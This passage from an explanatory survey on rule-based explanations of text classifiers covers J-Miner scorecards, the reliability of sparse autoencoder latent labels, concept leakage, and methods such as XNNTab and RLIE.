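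Finding the smallest set of variables for a given fidelity is NP-hard, but Gao and colleagues could check every variable alone and every pair. The best pairs reached 82.1% fidelity on average, only one point more than the first two variables in the ranking. They also proved that, on the data used for fitting, no scorecard could reach 90% with fewer than two variables for toxic comments or fewer than three for formality. J-Miner reached 90% with two variables for toxic comments and three for formality.

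The results were weaker for tasks with more than two classes. On a data set of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive language or normal, the scorecard agreed with the classifier on 66.0% of cases, hardly more than the 65.3% for literal words.

### Where the work has gone

These rules are short largely because the network has already done most of the processing needed to classify the text. On average, the word that names a variable occurs in the text in only 9.8% of the cases in which the variable is active. When Gao and colleagues ignored those cases and refitted the scorecards, fidelity hardly changed, at 88.6%. When they used only those cases, it fell to 63.3%. So the variable "bad" means something closer to "the network has detected something bad here" than to "the tweet contains the word 'bad'", and detecting something bad is already close to classifying the tweet as negative. The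 rules show how the variables combine to produce a classification, but not how the network computes them.

Excluding class names doesn't prevent this, because "hate" can stand in for "toxic" and "happy" for "positive". But the variables are not simply copies of the final answer. With activations from layer 14 alone, the scorecards for sentiment, film reviews and toxic comments had a fidelity of 83% to 89%. At that layer, the token where the classifier later gives its answer pointed to the right class in only 55% to 60% of cases. So the information was present at the words of the text before it reached that token.

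Gao and colleagues tried the same procedure on four tasks with two other kinds of variables: a translation into vocabulary words without the adjustment for later layers, and latents from autoencoders trained on each task's own data.

| Source of the 16 variables | Average fidelity | Complete English words among the 64 names |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 89.9% | 63 |
| Simpler translation | 90.8% | 24 |
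| Autoencoder latents | 91.7% | no names |
| Literal words | 68.0% | |

Sixteen latents work well here, even though Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage for latents. The two results are compatible because the studies had different targets and baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues predicted true labels and compared latents with probes that use all the activations. Gao and colleagues predicted the answers of a classifier trained for the task and compared latents with literal words. Comparing these latents with a linear classifier over all the final activations would be unfair, since the model's own last layer is such a classifier and reproduces every answer. The experiment tests how much fidelity is lost by using a rule that a person can follow.

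### The classifier's errors

The classifiers were wrong on 281 test cases across the six tasks. The scorecards gave the same wrong answer in 66.2% of these, whereas they agreed with the classifiers in about 90% of the cases the classifiers got right (calculated from the reported figures). Someone using the rules to find a classifier's faults would therefore miss about a third of its errors. Scorecards over literal words reproduced 50.9% of the errors, no better than random guessing. Towell and Shavlik's rules for DNA had the same weakness, but more severely.

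When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights to the true labels, keeping the same 16 variables, the new scorecards still reproduced 63.7% of the errors. So most of the agreement on errors comes from the variables, and very little from fitting the weights to the classifier's decisions. If the network wrongly activates the variable "hate" on a harmless comment, any sensible weight for that variable leads to the same mistake.

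### Deleting words

High fidelity doesn't prove that a rule relies on the same information as the classifier, so Gao and colleagues also edited the texts. In each text, they deleted the words where the lens had detected the active variable that contributed most to the scorecard's total. The classifier's own score should then fall if the variable had raised the total, and rise if the variable had lowered it. For comparison, they deleted the same number of words at random.

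In one comment, the lens found "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting these two words moved the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13, so it no longer classified the comment as toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" instead did not change the classification.

Deleting the words that the rules pointed to moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction in 61% of cases on average, compared with 48% for random deletions. The gap was statistically significant on all six tasks and ranged from 7 points for sarcasm to 21 for toxic comments. On film reviews, the score moved as predicted only 51% of the time, compared with 39% for random deletions. About a third of the texts were unsuitable for the test, for example because they had no active variable or because the edit would have removed at least half of the words. The test supports the claim that the rules point to words that affect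 the classifier's score, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single variable, since deleting a word usually changes several.

### Larger models and other ways to fill in the variables

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on four of the tasks with six classifiers from four model families, the largest with about 4 billion parameters. Fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3%, and the scorecards always beat literal words by at least 11.5 points. In the one family tested at three sizes, average fidelity fell slightly as the models grew, from 89.9% at 0.8 billion parameters to 89.3% at 2 billion and 87.7% at 4 billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and today's leading models are far larger. The tasks are also narrow, with one short question per text, and each set of rules describes only the classifier it came from.

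In a last experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a separate small model, with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables directly from the text. This let the unchanged scorecard run without the original classifier. Its fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, even though the small model predicted all 16 variables correctly for only 18% of texts and got an average of 3.7 wrong per text. When they also trained the small model to match the original classifier's answers, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the model predicted the variables less accurately.

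Most of the small model's mistakes pushed the total towards the classifier's answer. For the tweet about "twilight", the small model wrongly dropped "amazing" and added seven negative variables, which made the negative total much larger. In effect, the small model predicted the answer and set the variables to match. Gao and colleagues cite 2021 work describing similar leakage in concept bottlenecks. Such a system gives a short rule that agrees with the classifier more often than before, but the conditions the rule lists are often false.

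## Whether the names of learned features can be trusted

A message filter built on latents might contain the rule "if prize AND urgent wording, flag". This is as short as a rule over words, but "prize" is now a label for a latent. The rule is readable only if the latent is active for the messages the label suggests. Language models usually write the labels, since a dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents or more.

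### How labels are made and scored

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A program runs a large collection of text through the network and picks out passages in which the latent is active.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A language model gets the description and some other passages, and predicts how active the latent is in each.
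4. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

A simpler version, detection scoring, tests only whether the label can be used to pick out the passages in which the latent is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scored labels this way for dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, using 100 active and 100 inactive passages per latent. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a quarter of the labels below 0.62 and only a quarter above 0.8. If the score is the share of passages sorted correctly, guessing would give 0.5.

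Even a high score for a label can mislead, because most latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active in 0.2% of messages, and its label fits 95% of those and 5% of the rest. In a test with equal numbers of messages that do and don't activate the latent, predictions based on the label are 95% correct. In ordinary mail, however, fewer than 4% of the messages that fit the label activate the latent.

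The scores also do not measure how a latent affects the network's output, since both the label and the test rely only on when the latent is active.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues checked labels from a public collection of autoencoders for Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. The collection has about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. The table shows some of the labels that didn't fit.

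| Label (shortened) | What activated the latent |
|---|---|
| Coffee | The letters "coff", including those in "coffin" |
| Morocco | The letters "mor", including those in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", even in a text about photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
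| Climate change and its impacts | More than 96% of all tokens |

The "coffee" latent affected the model's output in the same way. When the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, it continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the latent, the model wrote "casket" instead. A rule with this latent as a condition would appear to be about coffee but would apply to funeral notices.

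J-Miner's variables stand for something broader than their names, and are usually active in texts that don't contain the word they are named after. This is the opposite of the problem with the "coffee" latent, which stands for a string of letters.

Latents with similar labels can also behave differently. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words. Within one layer, Ronge and colleagues found five latents with labels about coffee and chose ten words or phrases to fit each label. The latent with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists.

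The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common such errors are. Other labels matched the text their latents responded to. A different coffee latent responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and a latent labelled as expressing regret and sadness responded to words that express those feelings.

### Latents with missing cases

A label may fit every case where a latent is active but still mislead readers about the cases where the latent is inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* how this happens when a narrower latent takes over some of a broader one's cases.

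The researchers trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, it learned one latent for each. Then they made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 was then inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 represented both.

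The sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to merge two features into one latent. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" each have a direction of length 1, at right angles to each other. If each direction has its own latent, the word "short" activates both latents at a strength of 1, which adds 2λ to an L1 penalty with coefficient λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can produce the same activations at a strength of √2, which adds only 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the single latent because its penalty is smaller.

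Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it found all such tokens and no others. But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. This second latent included a small part of the direction for "starts with S". When the researchers removed that part, the second latent no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter.

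The study found absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. None of the autoencoders recognised first letters as well as ordinary linear probes did.

A rule for "starts with S" would have to join the main latent by OR with every latent that has absorbed part of it, and nobody has a list of these in advance. Looking at the passages that activate the main latent doesn't help, because the missing cases aren't among them. Detection scoring could catch these cases in principle, but a random sample of 100 inactive passages may contain few or none.

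### Different dictionaries from the same data

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, and the latents it ends up with depend on them. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order but different starting weights. They matched each latent in one dictionary with a partner in the other. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both parts of the autoencoder, the one that reads activations and the one that rebuilds them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

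By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the overlap was 30%. About 35% of the latents in any one of nine dictionaries for Pythia had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. So a rule may rest on a latent that has a clear meaning but would never have appeared in another training run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the network "truly" uses.

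The amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on up to 50 million tokens and compared them with others trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of latents that matched by the same standard.

| Training tokens | Autoencoder that limits the number of active latents | Autoencoder with an L1 penalty |
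|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Autoencoders trained on at least 25 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million, so good reconstruction is no evidence that retraining would produce the same latents. Latents that match only loosely may not share a meaning. In one pair with medium similarity, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

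Independent runs might match even less often. Ghosh and colleagues show three matched pairs of latents, and in two of them both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. With thousands of positions, this would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights.

The instability may harm rules less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and make predictions. The others have little effect individually, and many respond to rare details of spelling or format. One could therefore train several dictionaries and build rules only from latents that recur, much as stability selection keeps features that the lasso selects repeatedly. This wouldn't prevent absorption, since the penalty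 that causes it is the same in every run.

### New combinations of concepts

A latent's label can also fit familiar texts but fail when known concepts appear in a new combination. Suppose every training message that mentions a prize also contains a link. A latent that partly tracks links would then look like a good "prize" latent until someone sends a message about a prize without a link.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data, for which they knew the true concepts and their directions. They left certain combinations of concepts out of the training data, then tested whether a classifier could still recognise one of the concepts in those combinations. They used 50 to 10,000 concepts, always with fewer activations than concepts.

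The task is solvable, since a program that was given the true directions and searched for the best sparse combination separately for each input allowed about 97% accuracy on the new combinations. Autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the activations. An autoencoder estimates how active each latent is in a single quick step. The researchers replaced that step with the slower search and kept the learned dictionary, but this hardly helped because many of the learned directions were wrong.

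With up to 500 concepts, an older method that alternates between this search and updating the dictionary reached 92% accuracy, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With more concepts, it had trouble learning the directions too. The results may not carry over to real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text.

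### Concepts that carry the answer

Concept bottleneck models can still have the naming problem, even though people choose the concepts first and train the network to predict them. The predicted value of a concept can carry information about the label beyond the concept itself, which is called leakage.

For example, 200 of 1,000 messages have urgent wording, and 100 of these are unwanted. None of the other 800 is unwanted. If a filter knows only whether the wording is urgent, it can't separate the two kinds of urgent message, and will be wrong on at least 100 of the 1,000. Now suppose the network gives "urgent wording" a value between 0 and 1:

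| Messages | Value of "urgent wording" |
|---|---|
| Urgent and unwanted | 0.9 |
| Urgent and legitimate | 0.6 |
| Not urgent | 0.1 |

The network's value for urgent wording also encodes whether a message is unwanted, which the network has determined from other evidence. A cut-off of 0.5 identifies urgent wording perfectly, and a cut-off of 0.75 separates unwanted messages from legitimate ones without error. The filter's rule would be "if urgent wording is above 0.75, flag", which a reader would probably misread to mean that very urgent messages are unwanted.

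Rounding the values to 0 or 1 stops this leak but causes 100 errors. Other leaks remain possible, because the network can also get concepts wrong in ways that favour the right class. The small model that filled in J-Miner's 16 variables did this, and its fidelity rose although many of the variables were false. A better check is to replace the predicted concepts with values that people assigned. If accuracy falls sharply, the predicted values probably carried information beyond the concepts.

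### Describing latents by the original inputs

For tabular data, a rule over the original features can replace a vague label. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) train a neural network, split the activations of its last hidden layer into latents, and merge the remaining layers into one weighted sum of latents. For each latent, they then use a rule learner to search for a short conjunction that describes the training cases in which the latent is most active.

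The table compares their model, XNNTab, with other methods. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes.

| Data set | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost | Active latents per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 29 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 33 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3 |
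| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 32 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 27 |

XNNTab scores about 0.02 below XGBoost on average, and no worse than an ordinary neural network. But these scores are for the model that adds up the latents, while the rules only describe the latents. In the spam model, the rule for one latent requires few mentions of "edu", a certain share of exclamation marks and a long run of capital letters. It covers 42% of the messages that strongly activate the latent. For the latents that Elhadri and colleagues list from the income model, coverage ranges from 24% to 82%. Some latents have no rule but still contribute to the prediction.

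Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, which seems too generous. Each rule has at most three conditions, but a reader who works out a decision from the rules is using a different model, which could be much less accurate. For forest cover, the reader would also need to consider 115 latents per decision.

### Starting from words

Another approach is to write the feature in words first and have a language model decide whether it applies. The description then defines the feature, so it can't be a wrong label for something else. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, build weighted rules this way:

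1. A language model reads some labelled texts and proposes rules, such as that headlines presenting a surprising outcome attract more clicks.
2. For every rule and every training text, a language model answers +1 or −1 for the class that the rule predicts, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. The program drops rules that apply to less than 20% of the texts.
3. Logistic regression with an elastic net penalty gives each rule a weight, which may be zero.
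4. The language model sees the 20 texts with the largest errors and revises the rules or proposes new ones. The program keeps at most ten and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

The table shows accuracy with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model. For the middle column, the prompt included the finished rules and left the model to work out how to combine them.

| Task | Language model alone | Rules in the prompt | Weighted sum of rules |
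|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 53.9% | 65.7% | 70.9% |
| Posts showing stress | 64.7% | 77.5% | 82.3% |
| Headlines that attract readers | 61.2% | 66.9% | 67.0% |
| Highly cited papers | 62.5% | 60.4% | 64.6% |
| Text written by AI | 82.4% | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| Retweets | 63.5% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Average | 64.7% | 70.8% | 73.5% |

When the researchers also added the weights to the prompt, the average fell to 68.6%. So a weighted sum combined the rules better than the language model did, and a reader can also check it. Yang and colleagues compared RLIE only with other methods based on language models, so it isn't clear how much less accurate the rules are than a classifier trained directly on the texts. Learning the rules for one task took about 12 million tokens on average.

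The final models can be very short. One model for headlines has three rules, about surprise, relatability and urgency, with weights of 0.039, 0.005 and 0. Ignoring the constant term, the surprise rule determines the prediction in every case where it applies.

Leakage is possible here too. In the second step, the language model names a class instead of just checking whether the headline presents a surprising outcome. It could predict which headline will do well without using the rule, then present that prediction as the result of applying the rule.

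Researchers can also use latents to generate hypotheses in words. *HypotheSAEs* (Movva and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder on numerical summaries of documents, as *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) explains. A method such as the lasso selects the latents that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes how texts that strongly activate a latent differ from texts that don't activate it. Each description is a hypothesis about the outcome. Researchers can test it by checking which new texts fit the description, without using the latent, and predicting the outcome from that. A wrong description should make the predictions worse, which would reveal the error. *Position* (2025) argues that autoencoders are better suited to this kind of discovery than to working with concepts people already know.

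### Checking the language model's answers

A feature defined in words is only as reliable as the language model that applies it, and that reliability varies with the task. In *Auto-Features* (2026), people and a language model linked car adverts to lists of features. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the model and a person and 0.64 between two people. The 0.64 comes from only 108 tasks, so the difference means little, but the model seems about as reliable as another person. For evaluative language, such as praise and criticism, *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found too little agreement to train classifiers on either people's or language models' answers.

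A feature described in words is worth keeping only if independent annotators agree on when it applies and it improves predictions on new data. Annotators would easily agree on "contains a link" but might not on "sounds insincere". Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement between people, because the models may make the same mistakes.

Even a feature that passes both tests is partly unreadable. The rule "if urgent wording AND link, flag" is short, but a neural network with billions of weights determines whether the wording is urgent, and nobody can write out its computation as rules. People can compare its outputs with the feature's definition, one message at a time. For a latent, they have only a label guessed by another language model instead of a definition.
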